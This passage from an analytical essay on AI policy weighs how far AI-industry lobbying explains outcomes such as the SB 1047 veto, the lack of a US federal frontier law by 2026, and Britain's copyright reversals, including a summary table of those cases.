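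Groups that wanted stricter AI rules also backed candidates. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that these groups did well and the industry's campaign groups did poorly, but that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so some of the pro-safety groups' candidates would have won anyway.

The elections are fairly good evidence that the industry couldn't simply buy the Congress it wanted. They are weaker evidence about the industry's influence in 2023 and 2024, when lawmakers had not yet seen such a campaign fail and had more reason to fear one. A super PAC can also influence members it never advertises against, if they stay quiet to avoid becoming targets.

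### Where industry opposition is enough

AI companies lobbied most successfully when they wanted to block legislation. Their opposition to SB 1047, together with that of investors and prominent Democrats in Congress, is enough to explain the veto without reference to the actors' bills. Industry opposition also explains much of why Congress had passed no binding frontier AI law by the end of 2026, since a bill there has to clear several stages and opponents can stop it at any of them.

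The AI industry did worse when it needed a new law. The attempt to block state AI laws failed in 2025, and the package that would have revived it stalled in 2026. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI that year is an exception, but the German chancellor supported the industry and the Commission was already trying to simplify the EU's digital rules.

| Outcome | Can industry opposition explain it alone? |
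|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Yes |
| No binding federal frontier law by December 2026 | Largely, though disputes over state laws also caused delay |
| No British frontier law | Not on present evidence. Ministers also cited growth, access to models and the need for international rules |
| Frontier duties in the EU AI Act | No. It helps explain why they were weaker than some MEPs wanted |
| Copyright disclosure in the EU AI Act | No. The largest companies opposed it |
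| Failure of the ban on state AI laws | No |
| Britain's copyright reversals | No |

The British copyright reversals are the hardest outcomes to explain by industry lobbying. Rightsholders won both times, even though ministers had sided with developers. If AI companies got their way because they are rich and governments depend on them, the developers would have won.

The industry's lukewarm support for the opt-out plan may have made the plan easier to defeat. But companies had little reason to prefer the existing law, which left them exposed to claims for training in Britain, so their lobbying can't explain why ministers went back to it.

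Industry lobbying also cannot fully explain the wait for a frontier bill between June 2025 and March 2026. Peter Kyle tied the safety rules to copyright after a fight that the creators' allies had started, though companies may well have welcomed the delay and some may have asked for it.
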